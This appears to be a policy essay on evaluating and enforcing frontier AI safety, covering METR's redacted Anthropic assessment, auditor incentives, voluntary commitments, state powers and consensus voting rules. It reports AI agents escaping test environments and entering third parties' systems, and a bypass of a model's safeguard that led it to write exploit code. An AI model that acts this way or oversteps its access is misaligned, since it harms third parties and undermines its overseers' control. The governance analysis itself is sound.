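Anthropic had softened its position by the time it announced its terms later that week. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact what they write. Those in the top tier have access much like an employee's, with publication rights similar to the middle tier's. Evaluators in the upper two tiers may publicly challenge a redaction.

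METR is in the top tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights after the review.

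Anthropic reads SecureBio's review before deciding whether SecureBio passes probation. A probation period is understandable when a company is about to show outsiders its secrets, and SecureBio may well ignore the incentive to write a favorable review. But it would be better if the criteria for passing didn't include Anthropic's opinion of the review.

A company can also change the impression a report makes without removing its findings. In one incident, autonomous AI agents disrupted systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which summarises Reuters' reporting, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the incident and removed non-public data. The researchers said that the main conclusions had not changed. They may be right, but many officials and journalists will read only the opening pages,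 where emphasis matters a great deal.

More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation by the companies.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is the most informative recent case because METR documented both what it saw and what it could not publish. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors, dangerous capabilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

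METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, who held around 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. Anthropic showed them benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, forecasts for future models, and a private version of its August risk report. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the project was separate from the company's new programme of embedded evaluators.

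METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the staff on the project judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

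METR also found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it wasn't confident in this conclusion. With an earlier deadline or less detailed information, it might have published a different conclusion.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

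Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

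This argument is serious, because publishing the evidence could do harm if it explains how to speed up AI research. But Anthropic also has a strong commercial interest in hiding it from competitors, so the same redactions serve both safety and its business. A neutral reader with access to the full text could have judged whether each redaction was necessary, but the arrangement didn't include such a reader.

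METR could still criticise the company. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and said that the public version of the risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

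That criticism depended on seeing the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. In the private one, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence was defensible, but it made the company seem further from its threshold than its own analysis did.

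METR had also criticized Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic still gave METR extensive access that summer, so an evaluator doesn't always lose access after writing a critical report.

This case supports few general conclusions. METR is well known and hard to replace, and Anthropic had promised more outside scrutiny. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors may have taken a finding of rapid progress as good news. The case doesn't show what would happen if an obscure evaluator found something that would delay a profitable release. In 2025, after reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, METR warned that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer that tried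 to game the review.

### Factory auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on auditors paid by the companies they audit comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to choose and pay private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year randomised trial at 473 of these plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

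The researchers left 240 plants under the existing system. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians back-checked the auditors' work by measuring a random sample of the same emissions again, and the auditors knew this would happen. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to the accuracy of their readings.

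Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. For particulates, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the back-checks showed that the true share was 59%. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings.

The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the honesty of particular auditors.

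Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters made most of the reductions. Gujarat's regulator could fine or close plants, and it concentrated its heaviest penalties on extreme violators, so those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report.

### From smokestacks to AI models

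The incentive to please a client is the same in both industries, and the size of the Gujarat effect is a good reason to distrust any system in which AI developers choose and pay commercial evaluators. The effect is less relevant to METR, which takes no fee but depends on Anthropic for access. Paying METR from a central pool would not change that dependence.

Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke, but few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and they specialise in different areas. Assigning SecureBio at random to study whether AI is accelerating research would make little sense. A third party could still choose the evaluator for its expertise. This would stop the developer from picking a lenient one, which is probably most of the benefit of random assignment.

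Back-checks are harder to copy in AI. In Gujarat, a second team could visit the plant and measure the same pollutant against the same limit. An AI developer would have to preserve the exact version of the model and give a second team access to it. That team could easily check some results, such as a score on a fixed set of questions. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration would be harder to check because it drew on interviews and judgement as well as data, so another honest team could reach a different number.

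Because the researchers had hundreds of plants to compare, they could see that readings bunched suspiciously below the limit. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so even a biased evaluator might never produce enough reports for anyone to notice a pattern.

The auditors in Gujarat reported to a regulator with real powers, so the trial is weak evidence that honest reports alone will change a company's behaviour. Because the researchers introduced their changes together, the trial also doesn't show how much each one contributed, or whether the central pool would work without the others.

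### Changing the terms of dependence

Kalkar and colleagues propose an independent fund much like the Gujarat system. The law would require developers to pay into it, and its administrator would choose the evaluator for each test. Part of the fund would be a protected reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. This reserve would serve some of the same purpose as back-checks.

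A legal obligation to pay into a pool for AI evaluation is important because a voluntary pool would depend on developers choosing to keep contributing. Kalkar and colleagues contrast the US board that oversees company auditors, which collects mandatory fees, with Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on the company's platforms. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, so it can't take the money back, but the board relies on Meta to add more. A voluntary pool would also not secure access for evaluators unless developers had to admit the evaluator that the pool's administrator chose.

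Kalkar and colleagues propose that, to help settle disputes over access, the evaluator record in advance what it wants to find out and what evidence it needs. A developer that objected would have to offer an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision. If the evaluator still lacked the evidence, it could issue a finding of "insufficient evidence". This last idea is good and needs no new institution. At present, a developer that withholds data may get a vague or incomplete report, which it can advertise as a clean one. It would be much harder to do that with a formal finding that the evaluator could not tell whether the model was safe.

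Developers and evaluators should also settle publication rights before the test begins, when neither side knows the result. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Its contract with Anthropic shows that some of this is possible without a law. Kalkar and colleagues would go further and require a public statement of every evaluation's scope, overall result and limitations, with the full report going to the company and an oversight body. The oversight body would then know what the public version left out. It could also rule on disputed redactions by a deadline, so that an argument over trade secrets couldn't delay publication until after the release.

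Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt, but it is also the easiest to overrate. METR's statement that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence showed readers how far they were relying on METR's word, but it didn't let them check the conclusion. Evaluators should disclose free tokens, former employers and any hope of future work in the same way, since readers can't guess them. Individuals with a direct stake, such as a pending job offer, should recuse themselves. If the whole organisation has the conflict, there may be nobody else qualified to do the test, which is a good reason for a pooled fund to pay for training new evaluators as well as for evaluations.

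## What today's AI bodies can do about an unsafe deployment

An evaluator with good access and the right to publish can still only report what it found. If it reports that a model is too dangerous to release and the developer releases it anyway, somebody else has to act.

Developers have joined five arrangements that might seem able to act against an unsafe deployment. The Frontier Model Forum is the main industry association. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are promises companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Hiroshima reporting framework, which the G7 governments set up, collects companies' descriptions of their own safety practices. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (29 September 2026) and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (9 November 2026) are declarations that companies signed with heads of government.

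| Arrangement | Who decides that a member has failed? | Is the finding published? | What penalty follows? | Can the member block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Nobody, under its published criteria | No; members share some safety information with each other | None in the published criteria | No procedure to block |
| Seoul commitments | Each company, using thresholds it sets itself | The company reports on itself and may leave out sensitive details | None | It makes the judgement |
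| Hiroshima framework | Nobody | The OECD publishes the company's own answers | None | It writes the answers |
| White House Accord | In effect, a committee of the company's own board | No duty to publish | None | It can overrule or ignore the auditor without penalty |
| Paris Call | Nobody; national authorities keep the legal powers they already have | Signatories promise to publish "non-sensitive" results | None | It has room to limit outside evaluation |

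None of the five assigns an outsider to decide whether a member has failed, and none sets a penalty. The last column therefore matters less than one might expect, because a developer needs a veto only when there is a decision to block.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In the summer of 2026, TechCentral described xAI as the only major frontier lab outside the Forum, a description that leaves out Chinese companies. Members' representatives sit on the Forum's board, and members' fees pay for its work. The Forum's *Our mission* lists three tasks, none of which is judging members: supporting standards and best practices, advancing safety research, and helping companies, governments and others share information.

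The criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* require applicants to have published guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of their models, to support third-party evaluations, and to show that their safety reviews can lead them to delay or suspend a deployment. But the criteria include no procedure for dealing with a member that later ignores its own reviews, and no grounds for expulsion.

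All members of the Frontier Model Forum have signed an agreement to share safety and security information. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats of model theft or tampering, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company that finds a way around a rival's safeguards can warn the rival privately, which is useful because the same trick often works on several companies' models and publicity would help attackers. But sharing is voluntary and only members receive the information, so two members could know that a model was dangerous while its customers did not.

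The Forum would also take a legal risk if it tried to punish a member. A group of AI companies that jointly delayed another company's release could expect an antitrust lawsuit like those in *Hydrolevel* and *Allied Tube*, and it might have trouble proving that safety was its real motive. This is one reason to give a public authority, which has no product to sell, the power to stop a release.

### Seoul and Hiroshima

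The Seoul commitments come closest to a rule against unsafe deployment. Sixteen companies made them at first, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risks below those thresholds.

That promise is demanding, but the company that makes it also sets the thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. The commitments encourage the company to take advice from governments and other trusted parties. It must report publicly on how it is keeping its promises, but nobody is responsible for checking the report, and the company may leave out details that would increase risk or give away too much commercial information.

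Companies were supposed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Several missed that date, and the commitments set no penalty for missing it. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety rules, said the Paris summit should have turned the voluntary commitments into requirements, according to Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*.

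The Hiroshima framework is less demanding for companies. It grew out of a code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023 under Japan's presidency. Since 2025, the OECD has published companies' answers to a questionnaire on topics such as how they identify risks and secure their models. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. Outsiders can compare the answers, and a company may find it awkward to drop a practice it has described publicly. But the OECD does not audit the answers, so a company can describe a good procedure and then not follow it when a release is urgent.

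### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the Accord with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reprints much of the text, which commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
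2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

The external auditor has to establish whether the controls are "operating as intended", which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe to release. An auditor could truthfully report that every control worked as intended even if the model was dangerous because the company had designed controls that were too weak.

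The auditor's report then goes to a committee of the company's board. Independent directors are free of some of the pressures on managers, but they owe their duty to the company, and a shareholder with enough votes, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, can replace them.

The Accord has no penalties or enforcement mechanism. According to NDTV Profit (2026), it also leaves open who chooses the external auditors and what standards they apply. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that there is no common government-appointed auditor or testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so the audited firms will help write the audit criteria.

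Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It might also have slight legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive consumers and could conceivably treat a broken public promise about safety as deception. This is an unreliable safeguard, since the promises are vague and the administration that would have to bring the case prefers self-regulation.

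The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some when they met the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 3 December 2026. The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

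The promise about the board is weaker. In the White House statement that CNA (2026) quotes, the companies only "will aim to have" the independent committee meet by 31 January to review compliance with the Accord. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

A company with four weeks to hire an auditor will probably choose one it already knows. The dates are still an improvement, because an outsider can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, whereas nobody could tell when the original promise was overdue. Although the Accord does not mention it, an auditor's warning to a board committee about a hazard could also become evidence in a lawsuit if the company does nothing.

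Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was "a start" (Duball, 2026, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The Accord's text says it may make sense to turn the four layers into law.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call covers more ground than the Accord, but its commitment to outside evaluation is weaker. Developers promise without qualification to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. But they promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Both qualifiers are in the version in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

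The second qualifier weakens the promise more, because a company can keep its present terms for evaluators, however restrictive, and still argue that it is complying.

Another clause commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. The wording is strong, but its effect depends on what each country has enacted, and a developer has nothing to comply with in a country that has no safety standard for frontier models.

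Developers also promise to have mechanisms for shutting down models they control, including during training and internal use. Covering this period is good because many dangerous models may spend months inside a company before the public hears of them. The declaration gives nobody else the authority to order a shutdown.

Official texts differ on who signed the joint declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil society groups. The Dutch page, dated 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI.

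The declaration is open to new signatories, so the three extra states may have joined overnight, but that would not explain why Sakana AI is missing from the Dutch government's list. The leaders of all three states took part in the meeting, according to the French presidency's list in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), so the Dutch government may have confused participants with signatories.

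The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian text does not. No obligation depends on the word, but a body that wanted to hold members to the text would first need to know which version they had signed.

Developers can sign whichever set of promises suits them, or none. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call. Google and Meta had signed the Accord in Washington six weeks earlier. Microsoft signed the Call but not the Accord, and only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both.

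The signatories of the Paris Call plan to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a shared public repository, using a standard format. This could be the most useful part of the Call, because a standard format would let readers see when a result is missing, making it harder for a company to advertise a favourable test and omit an unfavourable one. It will only work if somebody other than the developer has a say in what counts as sensitive.

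The signatories agreed to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a legal scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the statement, but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, has similarly criticized voluntary compliance in general, which he says produces "only a suggestion, not a standard". This slightly understates the value of public promises, which at least give critics something to hold a company to. Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much critics can achieve by doing so.

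### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, a developer's description of a model and its safety tests. Google said the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a short card in mid-April and a more detailed one at the end of the month.

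Journalists and AI policy specialists pointed out the missing card in April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments.

Both sides had an argument. The Seoul commitments require public reporting but don't require a report on the day of a model's release. However, safety documentation is much less useful if people are already using the model when it arrives, and labeling a public model "experimental" does nothing to reduce its risks. A competent judge could have settled the dispute quickly, but the commitments don't provide one, so each side kept its position.

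Google was also a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, but the Forum's role does not include ruling on such complaints. Google faced no penalty under either arrangement. The criticism may have led it to publish the card sooner or in more detail than it had planned, though it had said from the beginning that it would publish one.

The letter could accuse Google of breaking a promise because Google had made one and anyone could see that it had published no model card. Outsiders can use a promise this way only if they can see that the company has broken it. If a company had quietly set a threshold too high or cut a test short, they might not have known there was anything to write a letter about.

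### Agents in other people's systems

In 2026, several developers' AI agents entered computer systems without permission. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then got into third parties' systems. Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models had gone beyond their test environments. OpenAI's agents caused the disruption at Hugging Face, and an OpenAI agent also entered an Australian government health website.

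Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the developers' own disclosures. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored some employees' concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face incident.

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, but it had no published procedure for naming a member that failed. Governments acting together were also reluctant to name companies. In September, 20 countries issued a statement at the UN warning of AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". The passages quoted in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) do not identify whose systems these were. The Paris Call, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, refers to "serious cyber and AI control incidents" without naming anyone.

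Australia did name a company. Its government commissioned a review of the OpenAI incident and released the recommendations on 10 November. According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, the government called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, and accepted all 18 recommendations. Australia was well placed to do this because it was a victim of the incident, could investigate its own website, and did not need OpenAI's vote.

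The incidents had other consequences. The Accord's clause about models that hack or enter systems followed the companies' disclosures. In early October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the FTC chairman, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The task force soon told AI companies to report and immediately remedy any rogue behaviour by their products, which Semafor's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) called a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over these firms. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The warning sounds tougher than the Accord but does not specify a penalty.

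Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow brought a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, alleging that it broke California's law on unauthorised access to computers. Courts can order a company to pay damages whether or not it has joined a standards or evaluation body, and they publish their judgments. But they are slow and usually act only after somebody has suffered harm.

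These events show that relying on developers to report themselves is awkward. Anthropic's four cases may mean that its models misbehaved more often than others, or that it looked harder and disclosed more. A body that named and punished companies based on their own reports would give them a reason to stop looking. Australia's review therefore recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, similar to existing rules that restrict how authorities can use information that companies volunteer. Such protections make sense for prompt and complete reports, but they should not cover a company that waits for the victim to discover the incident.

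### What a state can do without a company's consent

The EU has the most complete set of powers over general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, the European Commission supervises the companies that provide these models, mostly through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents and require access to a model, which it can evaluate itself or through independent experts it appoints. If it finds a serious problem, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

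A developer can respond to the European Commission's findings and challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, but it has no vote on the findings or the fine. Refusing to sign the code of practice does not exempt a developer from the EU AI Act, which applies to the models Meta offers in Europe even though Meta refused to sign. The law also deals with late documentation better than the Seoul commitments do, because companies that signed the code must report to the AI Office on their most powerful models at around the time of release. The public may see much less than the AI Office does, since the Act protects confidential information.

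The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers only since August 2026, so there is little record to judge. The powers also have gaps. The Act mostly applies to models that companies place on the European market, so it is less clear that the AI Office has authority over a model that causes problems during testing in California. A recall also does little about an open-weight model, because people who have already downloaded it can keep using it.

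Australia plans a regulator for every frontier AI company that operates there. Companies would have to control security throughout development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. The regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", while the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. Separate public bodies would thus handle testing and punishment, which is sensible because companies might be less willing to talk to a technical institute's experts if the institute also imposed fines.

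This is still a plan. The government has not published a draft law or a start date, and Piper Alderman lists basic unanswered questions, such as which companies count as "frontier", how large the penalties will be and what independent evaluation will involve. Australia is also a fairly small market, so a developer could respond to a strict rule by not releasing its newest model there.

### The June 2026 shutdown

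The United States has already taken models offline without a regulator or a law written for AI. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 under export controls a few days after launch. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had identified software vulnerabilities and in one case written code to exploit them. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide overnight and restored access about two weeks later, after negotiating with the government.

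No voluntary body has done anything comparable. The government did not have to persuade Anthropic that its model had failed a test, and Anthropic could not avoid the decision by outvoting other members or resigning, as it might in such a body. If the danger was as serious as the government feared, it was very important to decide within days.

But it is hard to say whether the danger was that serious. Anthropic disputed it and showed that less capable models from its rivals could do the same thing. If Anthropic was right, the government singled out one company for a weakness that others shared. Amazon, the source of the finding, also had its own interests, since it is a large investor in Anthropic and sells competing models. The finding could still be right, but those interests are a good reason for somebody without a stake to have tested several companies' models in the same way.

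Anthropic said that the negotiation to restore access had no rules or set procedure. The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, objected that export controls had become "a standing policy tool", available against any company "that becomes inconvenient". TechCentral said that the order stretched a legal regime built for physical goods to cover a cloud service. An official with this much discretion could use a safety concern as a pretext to punish a critic or favour a competitor, and a company that feared this might keep quiet about real faults.

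Publishing the rules would help. But in August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government had still not published them, even after meeting OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies at the White House. A secret rulebook favours developers with good contacts in government. It also makes it hard for anyone else to tell whether officials are treating companies alike.

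The shutdown affected users in every country, but only one government made the decision. A European hospital or an Australian software company that relied on Fable 5 had no way to object. The 20 states at the UN proposed exploring an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross dangerous thresholds. On the same day, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

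The objection about arbitrariness is strong, but it applies mainly to how the United States used its power. In June, Anthropic's chief executive argued for a federal agency with legal authority to block unsafe models. Such an agency could match the speed of the June order if the law let it suspend a release immediately but made the suspension lapse unless the agency published its reasons within a few days. Meanwhile, an independent evaluator could run the same test on rival models, and the company could appeal to a court.

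## How consensus rules let a member block its own sanction

In June 2026 one government took two AI models offline worldwide without asking any other country. An international body could spread that power among more countries, but its members would sometimes have to rule against one of their own. Many international organisations decide by consensus, and under strict consensus the accused member can block the decision by objecting.

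The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* defines consensus in a typical way, as no member present at the meeting formally objecting. Silent and absent members therefore count as agreeing. Unlike in ISO and IEC, nobody can overrule an objection.

### Twenty members and one accusation

Suppose a body with 20 members wants to suspend one of them for releasing an unsafe model. The accused member always objects. Each of the other 19 independently accepts the sanction with probability 0.95.

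Under full consensus, the chance of a sanction is zero, however strong the evidence. Under *consensus minus one*, the accused's objection doesn't count, but all 19 other members must accept the sanction. If each independently has a 95% chance of accepting, the chance that all do is 0.95^19, or about 0.38, so the sanction would usually fail. A two-thirds majority requires 14 of the 20 votes, so the sanction fails only if at least six of the 19 refuse, which would happen about once in 4,000 cases.

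Consensus minus one also becomes harder to reach as a body grows. With 50 members, the chance that a sanction passes is 8%. For a sanction to have a 90% chance of passing in a body of 20, each of the other 19 members would need to be more than 99% likely to accept it.

Members rarely decide independently, though. The accused may have firm allies, who object whatever the evidence:

| Rule | No firm allies | One | Five | Six |
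|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full consensus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Consensus minus one | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-thirds majority | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 0.49 | 0 |

A single ally can defeat consensus minus one. Frontier developers might easily find an ally, since they are few and have ties to each other, such as Amazon's stake in Anthropic.

Members can also vote the same way without favouring the accused, perhaps because they all trust the same expert. If all 19 always voted together and accepted the sanction with probability 0.95, it would pass with probability 0.95 under either consensus minus one or a two-thirds majority. With independent votes, the probability is only 0.38 under consensus minus one, but slightly above 0.95 under a two-thirds majority.

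### When the members fail to agree

The *default outcome* is what happens if the members can't agree. Under consensus rules, a member that prefers this outcome only has to block a decision. In the example, the accused company keeps selling its model while the deadlock lasts. Similarly, in the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds, a country generally keeps its right to trade unless the other participants agree to act.

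A body could reverse the default by suspending a model as soon as an evaluator reports a serious failure and requiring consensus to lift the suspension. The accused company would then vote to lift it, but any of the other 19 members could block that, including a competitor that gained from the delay. If the report was wrong, and each of the 19 had a 0.95 probability of voting to clear the company, its chance of getting the model back on sale would again be 0.38. A short automatic suspension, followed by a ruling from people outside the membership, would limit both the accused company's power to block a sanction and a competitor's power to prolong one.

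Defaults also affect a body's routine business. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which has 57 participating states, runs field missions whose mandates expire unless all the states agree to extend them. The Security and Human Rights Monitor reports that the OSCE had to close all its field missions in Ukraine because Russia refused to extend their mandates. Russia could do this without persuading anyone that the missions were doing a bad job. If an AI body's testing programme needed unanimous renewal every year, a developer that expected a bad result could end the programme by refusing to renew it.

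### The loser's veto in GATT

Trade disputes offer the best natural comparison of two default outcomes, because governments changed the default but kept the basic procedure. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) governed much of world trade from 1948 until the WTO replaced it in 1995. If one country accused another of breaking the rules, a panel could examine the complaint and write a report. But members had to adopt the report by consensus, so in practice the losing country had to agree.

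The WTO's *GATT disputes* counts 136 reports, of which members adopted 96 (71%). The accused country blocked 28 of the other 40, about a fifth of all reports. The remaining 12 failed for other reasons, such as nobody putting them forward for adoption.

Countries with a veto probably accepted so many findings partly because they expected to be on the other side of later disputes. The United States, for instance, made 93 complaints and faced 91. But the veto probably had effects beyond the 28 blocked reports. Some countries may not have complained because they expected a block, and some panels may have softened their findings to get the loser's agreement.

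The other members could also keep asking for a blocked report to be adopted. *U.S. Blocks Adoption of Panel Ruling Against Its Trade Law* (Raghavan, 1989) says that in June 1989 the United States blocked, for the fifth time, a panel report that found one of its laws discriminated against imported products in patent disputes. The WTO's *Reports* database lists the report as adopted, so the veto only delayed it. But a delay might be all a company needs if the AI model it sells will be obsolete within a year.

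GATT members adopted only 11 of the 27 reports issued from 1990 to 1995. Raghavan (1993) describes a GATT Council meeting at which members heard that disputes were increasing and fewer were being resolved.

### Findings that stand unless everyone rejects them

The WTO replaced the losing party's veto with *reverse consensus*, under which a finding stands unless every member agrees to reject it. Rejection is very unlikely because the winning party would have to agree to it.

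The rule applies at each stage of a dispute. An accused country can object the first time another country requests a panel, but the next time the request comes up at a meeting, the members must set up the panel unless they all agree not to. They must then adopt the panel's report within 60 days of its circulation, unless they unanimously reject it or one side appeals. The same rule applies to the appeal ruling, with a deadline of 30 days. If the loser still doesn't comply, the winner can ask to retaliate by withdrawing trade benefits worth as much as those it lost, and the members can refuse only if they all agree to.

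Reverse consensus prevents an alliance of any size from blocking a finding, provided at least one member wants the finding to stand. Trade disputes nearly always have such a member, because the complaining country has lost business. An AI safety dispute might not have one, because all the developers in a body might prefer to avoid a precedent even when a model endangers the public. They could then reject the finding unanimously. An AI body that adopted the rule would need either to include at least one member with no product to protect, such as a public authority, or to exclude members from the decision.

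The WTO also leaves the finding to panelists rather than members. Panelists serve as individuals, and governments may not instruct them. Citizens of the countries in dispute can't sit on the panel unless both sides agree. Without such safeguards, a finding written by an interested party could take effect automatically under reverse consensus.

### The empty Appellate Body

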